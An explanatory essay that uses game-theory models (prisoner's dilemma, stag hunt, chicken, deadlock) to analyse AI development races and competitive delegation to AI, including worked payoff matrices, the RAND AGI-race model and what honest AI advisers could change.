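# Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt or Chicken: Which Game Describes AI Races and Competitive Delegation to AI

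## What separates a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt, chicken and deadlock?

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use it to describe competition among companies that build AI, among the governments behind those companies, and among organisations that hand work and decisions to AI. They often call this competition a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by pressing ahead whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back.

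Other small games can look much like a prisoner's dilemma from outside. In a stag hunt, each side would prefer to hold back if it could count on the other to do the same. In chicken, each side wants the other to give way, and the worst outcome is that neither does. In deadlock, neither side wants a truce. An agreement that would hold without enforcement in a stag hunt would collapse in a prisoner's dilemma, and an AI adviser that truthfully served one side's goals would give different advice in the two games.

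### Two rivals, two choices

Two rivals, A and B, can each show restraint or race. For a company that develops AI, restraint means slower development, for instance longer safety tests before a release or a delay to the next large training run, and racing means going as fast as it can. For an organisation that only uses AI, restraint means keeping decisions about investments, suppliers or hiring with people, and racing means handing them to AI systems because its competitors might.

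Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence through many separate decisions to rely on AI, without an AI takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have served human interests largely because they needed human labour and thought, and that they could serve those interests less once AI supplies both.

Competition is one of the main forces in that account. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind firms that cede control, and possibly to become uncompetitive. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume, openly or tacitly, that AI progress continues without interruption. Whether it does depends partly on whether rivals can hold back, which in turn depends on the game they are playing.

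### Four payoffs and three comparisons

Each player can end up in one of four positions, and a letter stands for the player's payoff in each:

- T: it races while the other restrains.
- R: both restrain.
- P: both race.
- S: it restrains while the other races.

The letters stand for temptation, reward, punishment and sucker's payoff, names that suit the prisoner's dilemma better than the other games. A dominant strategy is a choice that is best for a player whatever the others choose. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

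If T is higher than R, a player wants to race against a rival who restrains. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) distinguishes this offensive incentive to defect from a defensive one. The defensive incentive exists if P is higher than S, because a player whose rival races is then better off racing too. These two comparisons determine how each player responds to the other. The players lose by racing together only if R is higher than P, meaning that they would have preferred joint restraint.

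| Game | Ordering | Offensive reason to race (T > R)? | Defensive reason to race (P > S)? | Joint restraint better than joint race (R > P)? | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both race |
| Stag hunt | R > T, P > S, R > P | No | Yes | Yes | Both restrain, or both race |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Yes | No | Yes | One races and the other restrains |
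| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Yes | Yes | No | Both race |
| Harmony | R > T, S > P | No | No | Yes in the example below | Both restrain |

The orderings for chicken and deadlock each add one condition to the three comparisons (R above S in chicken, T above P in deadlock), but these conditions do not change the equilibria.

The expectation that firms with strict oversight will fall behind is mostly a claim that P is above S. That can be true whether or not a firm would want to hand over decisions if its competitors kept theirs with people. The firm would want to in a prisoner's dilemma, where T is above R, but not in a stag hunt, where R is above T.

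### The five games in numbers

In each matrix, A chooses the row, B chooses the column, and A's payoff is listed first. Each player chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. The numbers are examples, and which matrix applies depends on assumptions about the prize for leading and the harm from racing.

*Matrix 1: prisoner's dilemma (T 7, R 6, P 5, S 3)*

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
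| **A restrains** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **A races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

*Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) retells the story that gives the prisoner's dilemma its name. The authorities can prove only a minor charge against two suspects. If both keep quiet, both get light sentences. If only one talks, that one goes free and the other gets a very heavy sentence. If both talk, both get moderate sentences. In Matrix 1, A gets 7 instead of 6 by racing if B restrains, and 5 instead of 3 by racing if B races. Racing is dominant for both, so they get 5 each when they could have had 6 each. Trust would not solve this, because A would still prefer 7 to 6 even if it were certain that B would restrain.

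The chapter *Game Theory*, in an online textbook on AI safety, uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain why AI races might continue even if every party agreed that they carried a high risk of catastrophe. The chapter correctly notes that an equilibrium can be worse for everyone than another available outcome. But a stag hunt also has such an equilibrium, so a race that all its participants regret could be either game.

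*Matrix 2: stag hunt (R 6, T 5, P 3, S 1)*

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

The stag hunt comes from Rousseau's story of a group of hunters who can trap a stag if all of them stay at their posts. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. In Jervis's version for arms policy, each state likes mutual disarmament best, then being armed while others are disarmed, then an arms competition, and last being disarmed while others are armed. In Matrix 2, A does better to show restraint if the other player does (6 against 5) and to race if the other player races (3 against 1). Joint restraint is therefore an equilibrium that needs no enforcement. The joint race is also an equilibrium, because a player who switches to restraint alone drops from 3 to 1.

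*Matrix 3: chicken (T 7, R 6, S 3, P 2)*

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **A races** | 7, 3 | 2, 2 |

In chicken, two drivers head towards each other down the middle of a road, and the one who swerves loses face. Matrix 3 differs from Matrix 1 only in P, which falls from 5 to 2. This removes the defensive reason to race, because a player facing a racing rival now does better to restrain and get 3. The offensive reason remains. In each of the two stable outcomes, one player races and the other restrains, and each player wants to be the one who races. In a third equilibrium, both players choose at random, each restraining half the time. Both options then give an average payoff of 4.5, and both players race in a quarter of cases.

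*Matrix 4: deadlock (T 9, P 7, R 6, S 5)*

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 6, 6 | 5, 9 |
| **A races** | 9, 5 | 7, 7 |

Racing is dominant in both Matrix 4 and Matrix 1, so an observer could not tell them apart from the players' conduct alone. But the players in Matrix 4 prefer joint racing, at 7 each, to joint restraint, at 6, so a mediator would have nothing to offer them. Oye relays a warning from the political scientist Harrison Wagner that analysts turn to the more interesting games too quickly. On this advice, someone who observes conflict should consider deadlock before asking why the parties missed a common interest. The warning also applies to AI, where analysts can easily assume that all the competitors would welcome a slower pace if they could arrange one.

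*Matrix 5: harmony (R 6, T 5, S 1, P 0)*

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Matrix 5 is the stag hunt of Matrix 2 with P lowered from 3 to 0. Restraint becomes dominant, and both restrain without any need for trust or a treaty. Oye gives the example of a convinced economic liberal, who thinks open trade best for a country whatever other countries do. (His formal test for harmony is slightly different. It asks whether a player prefers S to T, and Matrix 5 would fail it. The reasoning of his liberal, for whom openness is best in every case, matches the definition in the table.)

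All five matrices give A and B the same payoffs, but real rivals' payoffs may differ. If A has the payoffs of Matrix 1 and B has those of Matrix 2, A races whatever B does, and B races in response. One player with an offensive reason to race is therefore enough to stop joint restraint from being an equilibrium.

### How much confidence a stag hunt requires

In a stag hunt the right choice depends on what the other side will probably do. Let p be the probability, in A's estimate, that B restrains. Then A can expect:

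- from restraint: pR + (1 − p)S
- from racing: pT + (1 − p)P

Restraint pays more when p(R − T) is greater than (1 − p)(P − S). The left side is what A would lose by racing against a restrained rival, weighted by the chance that B is one. The right side is what A would lose by restraining while B raced, weighted in the same way. Solving for p gives the confidence threshold, the lowest probability of the other's restraint at which one's own restraint pays:

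**p\* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))**

For Matrix 2 this is (3 − 1) / ((6 − 5) + (3 − 1)), or 2/3. At that probability, restraint and racing each have an expected payoff of 4.33, so A is indifferent. If A puts the chance that B will restrain at 60 per cent, A should race, even though A likes joint restraint best and believes that B probably does too.

Game theorists describe this with the concept of risk dominance, which John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed. In a symmetric game like Matrix 2, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action a player would choose if the rival were equally likely to restrain or race. At those odds, restraint has an expected payoff of 3.5 and racing has 4, so the joint race is risk-dominant even though it gives each player half the payoff of joint restraint. The joint race is risk-dominant whenever the threshold is above one half, that is, whenever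 P − S exceeds R − T.

The sizes of the gaps between payoffs therefore matter as well as the order of the payoffs. Oye holds that, at least in theory, only the ranking of outcomes can affect the likelihood of cooperation in a game played once. That is correct for a player with a dominant strategy. In Matrix 2, the ranking also determines which outcomes are stable, but it does not settle the choice between them. *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (O'Neill, 1990) ranks the outcomes of the stag hunt from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). If those ranks were real payoffs, the threshold would be exactly one half, and neither equilibrium would risk-dominate the other. Widening the gap between P and S without changing the ranking can raise the threshold arbitrarily close to 1.

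Jervis reached much the same conclusion without the formula, arguing that cooperation becomes more likely when R and S rise, when T and P fall, and when each side grows more confident in the other. In a stag hunt, each of the four payoff changes lowers p\*, and the growth in confidence raises p. He put most weight on S, the payoff from being exploited. A hunter who will starve if he misses one meal is likely to chase the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. A state that could survive being cheated can wait and see what the other does. In his example, opponents and advocates of a crash programme to build the American hydrogen bomb disagreed about S. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe nearly certain.

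Suspicion can also be self-reinforcing. Jervis noted that a hunter who voices doubts about the others gives them reason to doubt him, which gives him better grounds for leaving. Cooperation is harder with more players. Suppose five rivals face the payoffs of Matrix 2, and a single racer is enough to spoil restraint for the rest. To hold back, each must be two-thirds confident that all four others will do the same. If their choices are independent, that requires about 90 per cent confidence in each one.

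Checking the payoff comparisons is safer than relying on the name a writer gives a game. Jervis argued that a proposed guarantee of fair payment for the property of white Rhodesians who left the country might persuade more of them to stay. He called their situation a prisoner's dilemma with many players, but he assumed that all were willing to stay if most others stayed, and that all wanted to be among the first out if there was going to be an exodus. Those are the preferences of a stag hunt, and they explain why the guarantee could work. It would raise S by improving the outcome for those who left last, so people would need less confidence that others would stay before choosing to stay themselves.

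### Arms races, and what counts as a payoff

These games came to AI from the study of war. O'Neill calls it a myth that game theory shaped nuclear strategy. Bertrand Russell compared the arms race to the teenage driving dare in 1957, but the mathematical game of chicken appeared only in 1965, when Anatol Rapoport, a peace activist like Russell, wrote down the matrix. By then the main tenets of nuclear strategy were in place. Glenn Snyder's 1971 article compared prisoner's dilemma and chicken as models of international politics. Jervis introduced the stag hunt to the field later. According to O'Neill, most game theorists had either never heard of it or thought it trivial, because one of its equilibria is ideal for everybody. Theorists continued to disagree about which game describes mutual deterrence. Frank Zagare derived a prisoner's dilemma from a set of axioms, while Steven Brams and Marc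 Kilgour disputed his assumptions and arrived at chicken.

Disputes of that kind are usually about payoffs. A payoff includes everything a player cares about in an outcome, such as profit, safety, reputation, conscience, or the satisfaction of beating a rival. Suppose a company would earn 9 by racing alone and 6 under joint restraint. On earnings alone, it has an offensive reason to race. If its directors also dread an accident, and the added risk matters as much to them as a loss of 4, then T falls to 5, which is below the R of 6, and the offensive reason is gone. Saying that such a company "would never race, because its directors are responsible people" is therefore consistent with game theory. It amounts to claiming that R is above T, and someone could look for evidence of that.

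Caring about rank has the opposite effect. O'Neill describes the realist school of international relations, which holds that states seek power and measure it against the power of others. Suppose each state in Matrix 2 cares only about the gap between its own payoff and its rival's. Racing alone is now worth 4 (5 minus 1), restraining alone is worth −4, and joint restraint and a joint race are both worth 0. Racing is now dominant, and joint restraint is no better for either state than a joint race, even though the material payoffs have not changed.

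Since players act on outcomes as they see them, a mistaken or incomplete ranking can start a race by itself. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson weighed three possibilities: Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, or both build. He reasoned that if both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off than before, but that it would be much worse off if Russia built alone, so on balance it was better to build. He had compared P with S and found a defensive reason to race. But he left out R, the case in which neither side built, so he could not tell whether Britain and Russia were in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a deadlock.

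## What can honest advice change in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt?

An adviser who read Nicholson's memorandum could have pointed out that he had left out the case in which neither side built the railway. Whether this would have changed his recommendation depends on how the payoff in that case compared with the ones he had considered. Similarly, an AI system that advises a company on whether to delay a training run can supply facts the company lacks, but those facts matter only if they could change which choice is better.

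An honest adviser is an AI system that truthfully tells one principal (the company, state or person it works for) what serves that principal's own goals. The definition is narrow. The adviser gives weight to the rival's interests only as far as its principal does, and it owes the rival no information. It can report on four things:

- the principal's own payoffs, such as what an accident would really cost it
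- the rival's preferences, such as whether the rival would race against a competitor that held back
- the rival's intentions, meaning what it currently plans to do
- the rival's beliefs about the principal, including what it expects the principal to do

A report on the principal's own payoffs can change which game the principal thinks it is playing, but a report on the rival can change only the principal's estimate of p, the probability that the rival will show restraint.

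### Why truth about the rival changes nothing in a prisoner's dilemma

The advantage of racing is A's expected payoff from racing minus its expected payoff from restraint:

**p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S)**

In a prisoner's dilemma, T is above R and P is above S, so both brackets are positive. Since p lies between 0 and 1, the whole expression is positive whatever A believes about B. In Matrix 1 it equals 2 − p, so racing is better by 2 if B is certain to race and by 1 if B is certain to restrain. If an adviser learns that B sincerely intends to hold back, that information is relevant to A's profits, but the adviser must still recommend racing.

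The proof assumes that p is the same whichever choice A makes. If A were sure that B would copy its choice, A would restrain, because it would get 6 from restraint and 5 from racing. Players who choose only once, without seeing each other's choice, cannot rely on being copied, but rivals who meet repeatedly sometimes can.

Negotiation does not help either. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of Susan and Roberto, partners who each choose high or low effort. They get 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if neither does. If only one works hard, that partner gets 5 and the other gets 8. Susan promises high effort and says she expects the same of Roberto. She has no reason to keep the promise, and she would like him to believe it whatever she plans to do. Even if he believes her, he does better by shirking.

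An enforceable agreement could help, because it changes the payoffs. If a treaty fined anyone who races in Matrix 1 by 1.5, T would fall from 7 to 5.5 and P from 5 to 3.5. Racing would no longer beat restraint against a restrained rival, so the game would become a stag hunt with a confidence threshold of one half. A fine above 2 would make restraint dominant. The threshold also depends on who has to pay. If only a player who raced against a restrained rival paid the 1.5 fine, P would stay at 5 and the threshold would be 0.8.

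An honest adviser could recommend such a treaty to either side, since both prefer a payoff of 6 to one of 5. But until something enforces the treaty, the adviser would have to recommend racing. Private threats can also deter defection, as a fine would. Farrell and Rabin remark that a real prisoner might threaten to kill an accomplice who talks, and the accomplice might believe it.

The adviser could also correct a principal who has misjudged its own payoffs. If racing carries an expected loss of 1.5 that A had overlooked, pointing this out has the same effect on A's choice as the fine. Farrell and Rabin report that people who play a prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes in experiments often behave as if they want to cooperate when the other player does. These people may care about more than the money, in which case an adviser that counted only the money would misdescribe their situation.

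This kind of correction has two limits. It has to reach both sides, because B will still race if it has the payoffs of Matrix 1. It can also favour racing, because a principal that had exaggerated the danger of an accident might learn from an honest adviser that it was in a prisoner's dilemma.

### A stag hunt with a doubtful rival

In the stag hunt of Matrix 2 (R 6, T 5, P 3, S 1), restraint gives A the higher expected payoff only if p, the probability that B restrains, is above 2/3. Suppose A thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that B is a type that always races. Then p is at most one half, even if B would certainly restrain otherwise. An adviser with no better information should therefore recommend racing.

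Suppose the adviser obtains reliable evidence that B has stag-hunt preferences too. Let h be the probability that B always races, and q the probability that B restrains if it is not that type. The probability that B restrains is then p = (1 − h)q. The evidence lowers h from one half to zero, which raises the highest possible p from one half to 1. If A also puts q at 80 per cent, it can expect 5 from restraint and 4.6 from racing, so the adviser now recommends restraint. Weaker evidence could also be enough, because restraint can be A's better choice at any h below one third. At an h of 10 per cent, however, q must be above 74 per cent.

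Evidence about B's preferences does not settle the value of q. B will restrain only if it is at least two-thirds confident that A will, and B may have the same doubts about A that A had about B. If B thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that A always races, B will race. If A's adviser knows this, it should tell A to race as well, even though the good news about B's preferences was true.

So the rival needs reassurance too. Even if each side knows that the other prefers mutual restraint, they may still race, because both racing is also an equilibrium. Two honest advisers, one on each side, could both recommend racing, and each would be right given the other's recommendation. The same is true if both recommend restraint. Honesty alone therefore doesn't determine the outcome of a stag hunt, because either forecast can come true when both sides act on it.

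### Why a promise to restrain proves little

A could tell B that it will hold back, but without enforcement this is cheap talk, meaning a statement that binds nobody and doesn't itself change the speaker's payoff. Cheap talk can still carry information. In another example from Farrell and Rabin, an employer has a demanding job and an easy one, and Sally knows her own ability. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, the employer can ask her which one suits her, but if the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless of her ability, the employer learns nothing from her answer. An adviser reporting to a principal whose goals it shares is in the first position, while a rival making promises may be in the second.

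Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that promises in a stag hunt are uninformative. In his example, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If they split, the rabbit hunter gets 8, because no one else is hunting rabbits, and the stag hunter gets 0. Suppose Artemis tells Calliope that she will hunt stag. If Artemis thinks Calliope believes her, she does best by keeping her word. Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-committing. But if Artemis secretly plans to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to hunt stag, because she will then get 8 instead of 7. She would therefore make the same promise whatever her plan, so Calliope learns nothing from it.

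The objection depends on T being above P, which is not part of the definition of a stag hunt. If a racer did no better against a restrained rival than against another racer, it would have nothing to gain from a false promise. In AI competition, T is probably above P, because a rival that holds back leaves the racer more of the market or the strategic lead. In Matrix 2, a player that intends to race gains 2 by persuading the other to hold back.

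Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, give the Anglo-German naval accord of 1935 as a case of such deception. It limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one. The British thought trusting Hitler was worth the risk, but he was signing treaties he did not intend to respect.

Farrell and Rabin accept Aumann's logic but suspect that talk would still do a good deal to help the hunters coordinate on the stag. They note that people start from the literal meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. They also compare the hunters to two firms, one of which tells the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." Each firm would like the other to cut output even if it did not plan to cut its own, so Aumann's objection applies. Yet antitrust law treats such conversations as dangerous, and Farrell and Rabin find that experiments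 generally support that concern.

This reply is a considered guess, and the comparison with the two firms is weaker than it looks. Those firms compete repeatedly, so each can punish a broken promise by raising output later, which a player who chooses only once cannot do.

The height of the threshold probably matters too. Each of Aumann's hunters needs to be seven-eighths sure that the other will cooperate. In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) ask whether the reader would take a bet that pays $10,000 if a second person accepts a similar bet and costs $90,000 if that person declines. The threshold for this bet is 90 per cent, and they believe many people would hesitate even after talking to the other person.

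### How a small chance of a bad rival can spread

In the example with Matrix 2, A could tolerate a 10 per cent chance that B always races, but only because every other type of B had the same payoffs and A knew them. If payoffs vary, a similar chance can be enough to prevent cooperation. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström (2011) model a case where each side knows its own cost of racing but not the other's.

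The following numbers fit their model. If both sides hold back, each gets 0. Racing lowers a side's payoff by its own fixed amount, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 9. A side that races also gains 1 if the other holds back. A side that holds back while the other races loses 10.

A side with a cost below 1 always races, and there is a one-in-nine chance of meeting one. Every other side has the payoffs of a stag hunt. Even if all of these other sides restrained, one with a cost of 1.5 would have an expected payoff of −1.11 from restraint and −0.61 from racing, because its rival might be a side that always races. So it races too, as does every side with a cost below 2. Two sides in nine now race, which is enough to make every side with a cost below 3 race, and so on up to 9. Even a side with a cost of 8.9 ends up racing, though it would restrain if it were just over 12 per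 cent confident that its rival would.

Talk can sometimes stop this spiral, and Baliga and Sjöström present their result as an answer to Aumann. All sides want their rival to hold back, but some also badly want to know what the rival will do, so they can match it. In their equilibrium, each side first says either "hawk" or "dove". The toughest and the most peaceable sides say "dove", because that gives them the best chance of the rival holding back. Those in between say "hawk", because that removes their uncertainty. If both say "hawk", both hold back, but if the messages differ, both race. If both say "dove", the peaceable sides hold back and the toughest ones exploit them.

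This removes the middle group from the encounters between doves, and the spiral can't spread without that group. But always-racers must be very rare for this to work. With the numbers above, the equilibrium equations have no solution. If the gain from racing alone falls from 1 to 0.01, only one side in 900 always races. Everyone still ends up racing without talk, but with talk the equations give joint restraint in about 82 per cent of cases.

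Two governments or companies seem unlikely to settle on this exact code, in which a pair of threats leads to peace. But the result refutes the claim that talk can never convey anything when every side wants its rival to show restraint. Baliga and Sjöström add that the result does not extend to a prisoner's dilemma, where both players are known to be always-racers. They also hold that if the rival is probably an always-racer, nothing can persuade a side with stag-hunt preferences to trust it.

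### Doubts about what the other side knows

Coordination can also fail when neither side doubts the other's character. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) describes two players, only one of whom learns which of two games they are in. The argument can be adapted to the matrices used here. Suppose the probability is 0.51 that racing is not dangerous and 0.49 that it is, the starting probabilities that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* uses for its two games. If racing is not dangerous, both players have the payoffs of Matrix 1 and should race. If it is dangerous, they have the payoffs of Matrix 2.

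Only A learns whether there is danger. If there is, A's computer automatically sends B a message. B's computer confirms receipt, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on, until a message is lost. Each message has a small probability ε of being lost. Both players then choose.

1. If there is no danger, A races.
2. If B receives nothing, there is probably no danger (0.51, against 0.49ε for a danger whose message went astray). B races.
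3. If A has sent a message and received no confirmation, either its message failed, with probability ε, or B's reply did, with probability (1 − ε)ε. The first is slightly more likely, and in that case B races. A is therefore less than 50 per cent confident that B will restrain, and it needs 67 per cent. A races.
4. If B has received one message and no reply to its confirmation, the same calculation applies to B, and then to A again at the next step.

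The same argument applies after any number of messages. After a hundred, both players know that there is danger, and each knows that the other knows, through many layers, but both still race. They lack common knowledge, which requires infinitely many layers. The argument depends on a demanding threshold. If the threshold were 0.4 and ε were small, A's confidence after its first unanswered message could be high enough for restraint.

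Real negotiators do not exchange automatic confirmations until one fails, but *Faulty Communication* finds that the result also holds with more realistic message timing and with more than two players. A different channel can avoid this result. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players in the same way, and they can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough. With a threshold of 2/3, it is enough that the mediator's separate messages to A and B each fail less than a third of the time, because a player who receives the news can then be more than two-thirds confident that the other has it too. Two advisers who each brief only their own principal do not provide this assurance.

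The same difficulty arises when both players study the same danger and reach slightly different estimates. Game theorists call this a global game, a term from van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, work through van Damme and Carlsson's simple investment example, which translates easily to restraint and racing. Racing always pays 0. Restraint pays θ if the rival also restrains and θ − 1 if it does not. Restraint is dominant if θ is above 1, and racing is dominant if θ is below 0. In between, the game is a stag hunt with a threshold of 1 − θ. Each player sees only a private estimate of θ, with a small random error.

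A player whose estimate is below 0 races. A player whose estimate is barely above 0 knows that the rival's estimate is about as likely to be lower as higher, so there is a roughly even chance that the rival will race. The reward for restraint is too small to justify that risk, so this player races too, and the same reasoning then applies to slightly higher estimates. Similarly, a player whose estimate is above 1 restrains, which makes restraint safe for players whose estimates are slightly below 1.

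Both arguments lead to a cut-off of one half. A player whose estimate is exactly at the rival's cut-off expects the rival to restrain half the time, so restraint is worth the estimate minus one half. The only stable rule is therefore to restrain if the estimate is above one half, which means the confidence threshold is below one half. This holds however small the errors are. Van Damme and Carlsson proved more generally that in two-player, two-choice games, each player must make the risk-dominant choice as the errors vanish, which in Matrix 2 is racing.

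Restraint is harder to reach with more players. Van Damme and Carlsson's paper on stag hunts considers a hunt that succeeds only if all n hunters take part. If the hunters have slightly noisy estimates of the payoffs, they join only when the safe option is worth less than 1/n of a share in the stag, or a fifth of a share when there are five hunters.

Doubt does less damage in another case that Van Damme and Carlsson consider, where each hunter has a small, independent chance of meeting an unusually tempting hare. If that chance is small enough given the number of hunters, those who don't meet one can still reasonably keep hunting the stag. In the global game, the damage comes from players making errors about the same quantity, so each player's estimate is also a clue to what the rival has seen. Two laboratories that run separate tests for the same danger look more like the global game. Doubts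 about the private ambitions of each laboratory's directors are closer to the independent case, although Baliga and Sjöström's spiral can still arise there if the ambitions vary enough.

Public information weakens the global-games result. Morris and Shin observe that people who hear a public announcement learn about the facts and also about what the other listeners now believe. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2007) lists the criticism that the single outcome depends on the relative precision of private and public signals, and that public information can bring back the second equilibrium. For two AI developers, a published test result could therefore do more for restraint than the same result given to each confidentially. It would make joint restraint possible again, but the joint race would remain possible too.

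### The conditions for joint restraint

In a single choice between two rivals, honest advice is compatible with joint restraint only if R is at least as high as T for both, once each has judged its own payoffs correctly. Each must also be confident enough in the other to meet its own threshold. In a stag hunt these conditions allow joint restraint without ruling out a joint race. For honest advice to lead to restraint, the players also need one of the following:

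- **One player restrains in any case.** For that player S is above P, as well as R above T, and the other player knows it. The other, who also has R above T, then does best to restrain.
- **Both players share an expectation.** They learn the relevant facts together, both advisers recommend restraint, and each player is confident enough that the other will follow the recommendation.
- **The thresholds are low.** If each player has only a private and slightly noisy estimate of the payoffs, as in van Damme and Carlsson's model, the two thresholds must add up to less than 1. For players with identical payoffs, each threshold must be below one half.

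Matrix 2 fails the first test because P is 3 and S is 1, and it fails the third because its thresholds add up to 4/3. Its players would need the shared expectation, which private advice alone cannot create. An agreement that protected a player who held back alone could remove that need. If it raised S from 1 to 2.5 for both players, each threshold would fall to one third, and advisers working from separate, imperfect estimates would recommend restraint.

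## Which assumptions decide the game that an AI race is?

The payoffs in Matrices 1 to 5 were examples. To tell which matrix fits a real race, a modeler has to derive the payoffs from factors such as the value of leading and the damage the race might do. Several published models do this, and their results differ because of a few assumptions.

### The prize for coming first against the shared harm

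In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all work of economic or military importance. Each country chooses once between baseline development and accelerated development, which gives less priority to reducing risk. Restraint here means choosing the slower baseline. AGI arrives whatever the countries choose, and exactly one of them builds it first.

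The model has four quantities. (A and B, the names of the two rivals so far, stand for values from here on.)

- A: the value of coming first.
- B: the value of coming second, which is above zero because the second country can still adopt the technology.
- x: the chance that a country that restrains comes first against one that races. It lies between 0 and one half.
- c: the shared harm, which falls on both countries if either of them races.

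If both restrain, each has an even chance of coming first, so R is the average of A and B. If both race, each still has an even chance, but both suffer the harm. If only one races, that one comes first with probability 1 − x.

Racing against a restrained rival thus raises a country's chance of first place from 0.5 to 1 − x. Multiplying that increase by the first-mover advantage, A − B, gives the gain from racing:

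**g = (0.5 − x)(A − B)**

The other three payoffs follow from R:

- T = R + g − c
- P = R − c
- S = R − g − c

T − R is therefore g − c, and P − S is g. The defensive reason to race exists for any positive g, however large the harm, while the offensive reason exists only if g exceeds c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if g exceeds c. If c exceeds g, it is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, and the confidence threshold is g/c.

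Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. Then R is 6 and g = 0.25 × 8 = 2. A shared harm of 1 produces the prisoner's dilemma in Matrix 1, and a shared harm of 3 produces the stag hunt in Matrix 2, where the threshold is 2/3.

Abraham and colleagues write that once c exceeds g, the gain from racing, joint restraint is as stable as a joint race. This is true in that both are equilibria, but if g is 2 and c is 2.1, each country needs to be 95 per cent confident that the other will restrain itself. The required confidence falls below one half only when c is above 4, twice the gain from racing. When c is between 2 and 4, a treaty could hold without enforcement, but advisers working from separate and slightly noisy estimates would still recommend racing.

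The game also depends on how much haste improves a country's chance of winning and how much second place is worth relative to first. The examples here keep c at 1, which gave a prisoner's dilemma. If x rises from 0.25 to 0.4, because haste does little to improve a country's chance of winning, g falls to 0.8 and the game becomes a stag hunt with a threshold of 0.8. If x stays at 0.25 but second place is worth 7 instead of 2, g falls to 0.75, with a similar result. If second place is worth more than first, as it might be if followers can cheaply copy the leader, g is negative and restraint is dominant.

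### How much harm the second racer adds

In the RAND model, c is the same whether one country races or both do. A country that joins a race already under way adds nothing to the danger, so it always has a reason to join. Abraham and colleagues say that the game would change if the danger were greater when both race, but they do not solve that case. The calculation below extends their model.

Let the harm be c1 if one country races and c2 if both do. Then T is R + g − c1, S is R − g − c1, and P is R − c2. There is an offensive reason to race if g is above c1, and a defensive one if g is above c2 − c1. In both cases a country is comparing the gain from racing with the harm that its own racing adds. With the same A, B and x as before, R is 6, g is 2, and different harms produce all five example matrices:

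| c1 | c2 | Harm the second racer adds (c2 − c1) | T, R, P, S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 7, 6, 5, 3 | Prisoner's dilemma (Matrix 1) |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 5, 6, 3, 1 | Stag hunt (Matrix 2) |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 7, 6, 2, 3 | Chicken (Matrix 3) |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 9, 6, 7, 5 | Deadlock (Matrix 4) |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 5, 6, 0, 1 | Harmony (Matrix 5) |

In the stag hunt, the first country to race causes most of the harm. In chicken, one country racing is tolerable but both racing is a disaster, perhaps because a country racing alone can keep testing. Deadlock requires the harm from racing to be negative, meaning that faster development benefits both countries on balance. Abraham and colleagues consider this implausible, but a government that expected great benefits from AGI and little danger would believe it.

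In an appendix, Abraham and colleagues find that chicken and harmony arise only under odd assumptions, such as that going slower makes a country more likely to come first. But if the second racer can also add harm, both games can arise without such assumptions.

Extra harm from the second racer can also make cooperation easier in a stag hunt. If c1 is 3 and c2 rises from 3 to 4, P falls from 3 to 2 and the confidence threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

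If each racer adds the same amount, so that c2 is twice c1, the two comparisons become identical. Either racing or restraint is then dominant, and the game cannot be a stag hunt or chicken. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) finds the same pattern in a game where two players decide whether to press a button that starts recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A parameter r measures the risk. If the two players' risks add up, r = 3/4 gives a prisoner's dilemma, while r = 3/2 makes pressing harmful even to the player who presses. If the risks do not add up, r = 3/2 gives a stag hunt.

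Which game an AI race is depends a good deal on whether a second racer makes things worse. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives one reason to think it does. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting a fixed pool among more firms shifts resources towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. But if only the first system to arrive matters, a second racer might add very little risk.

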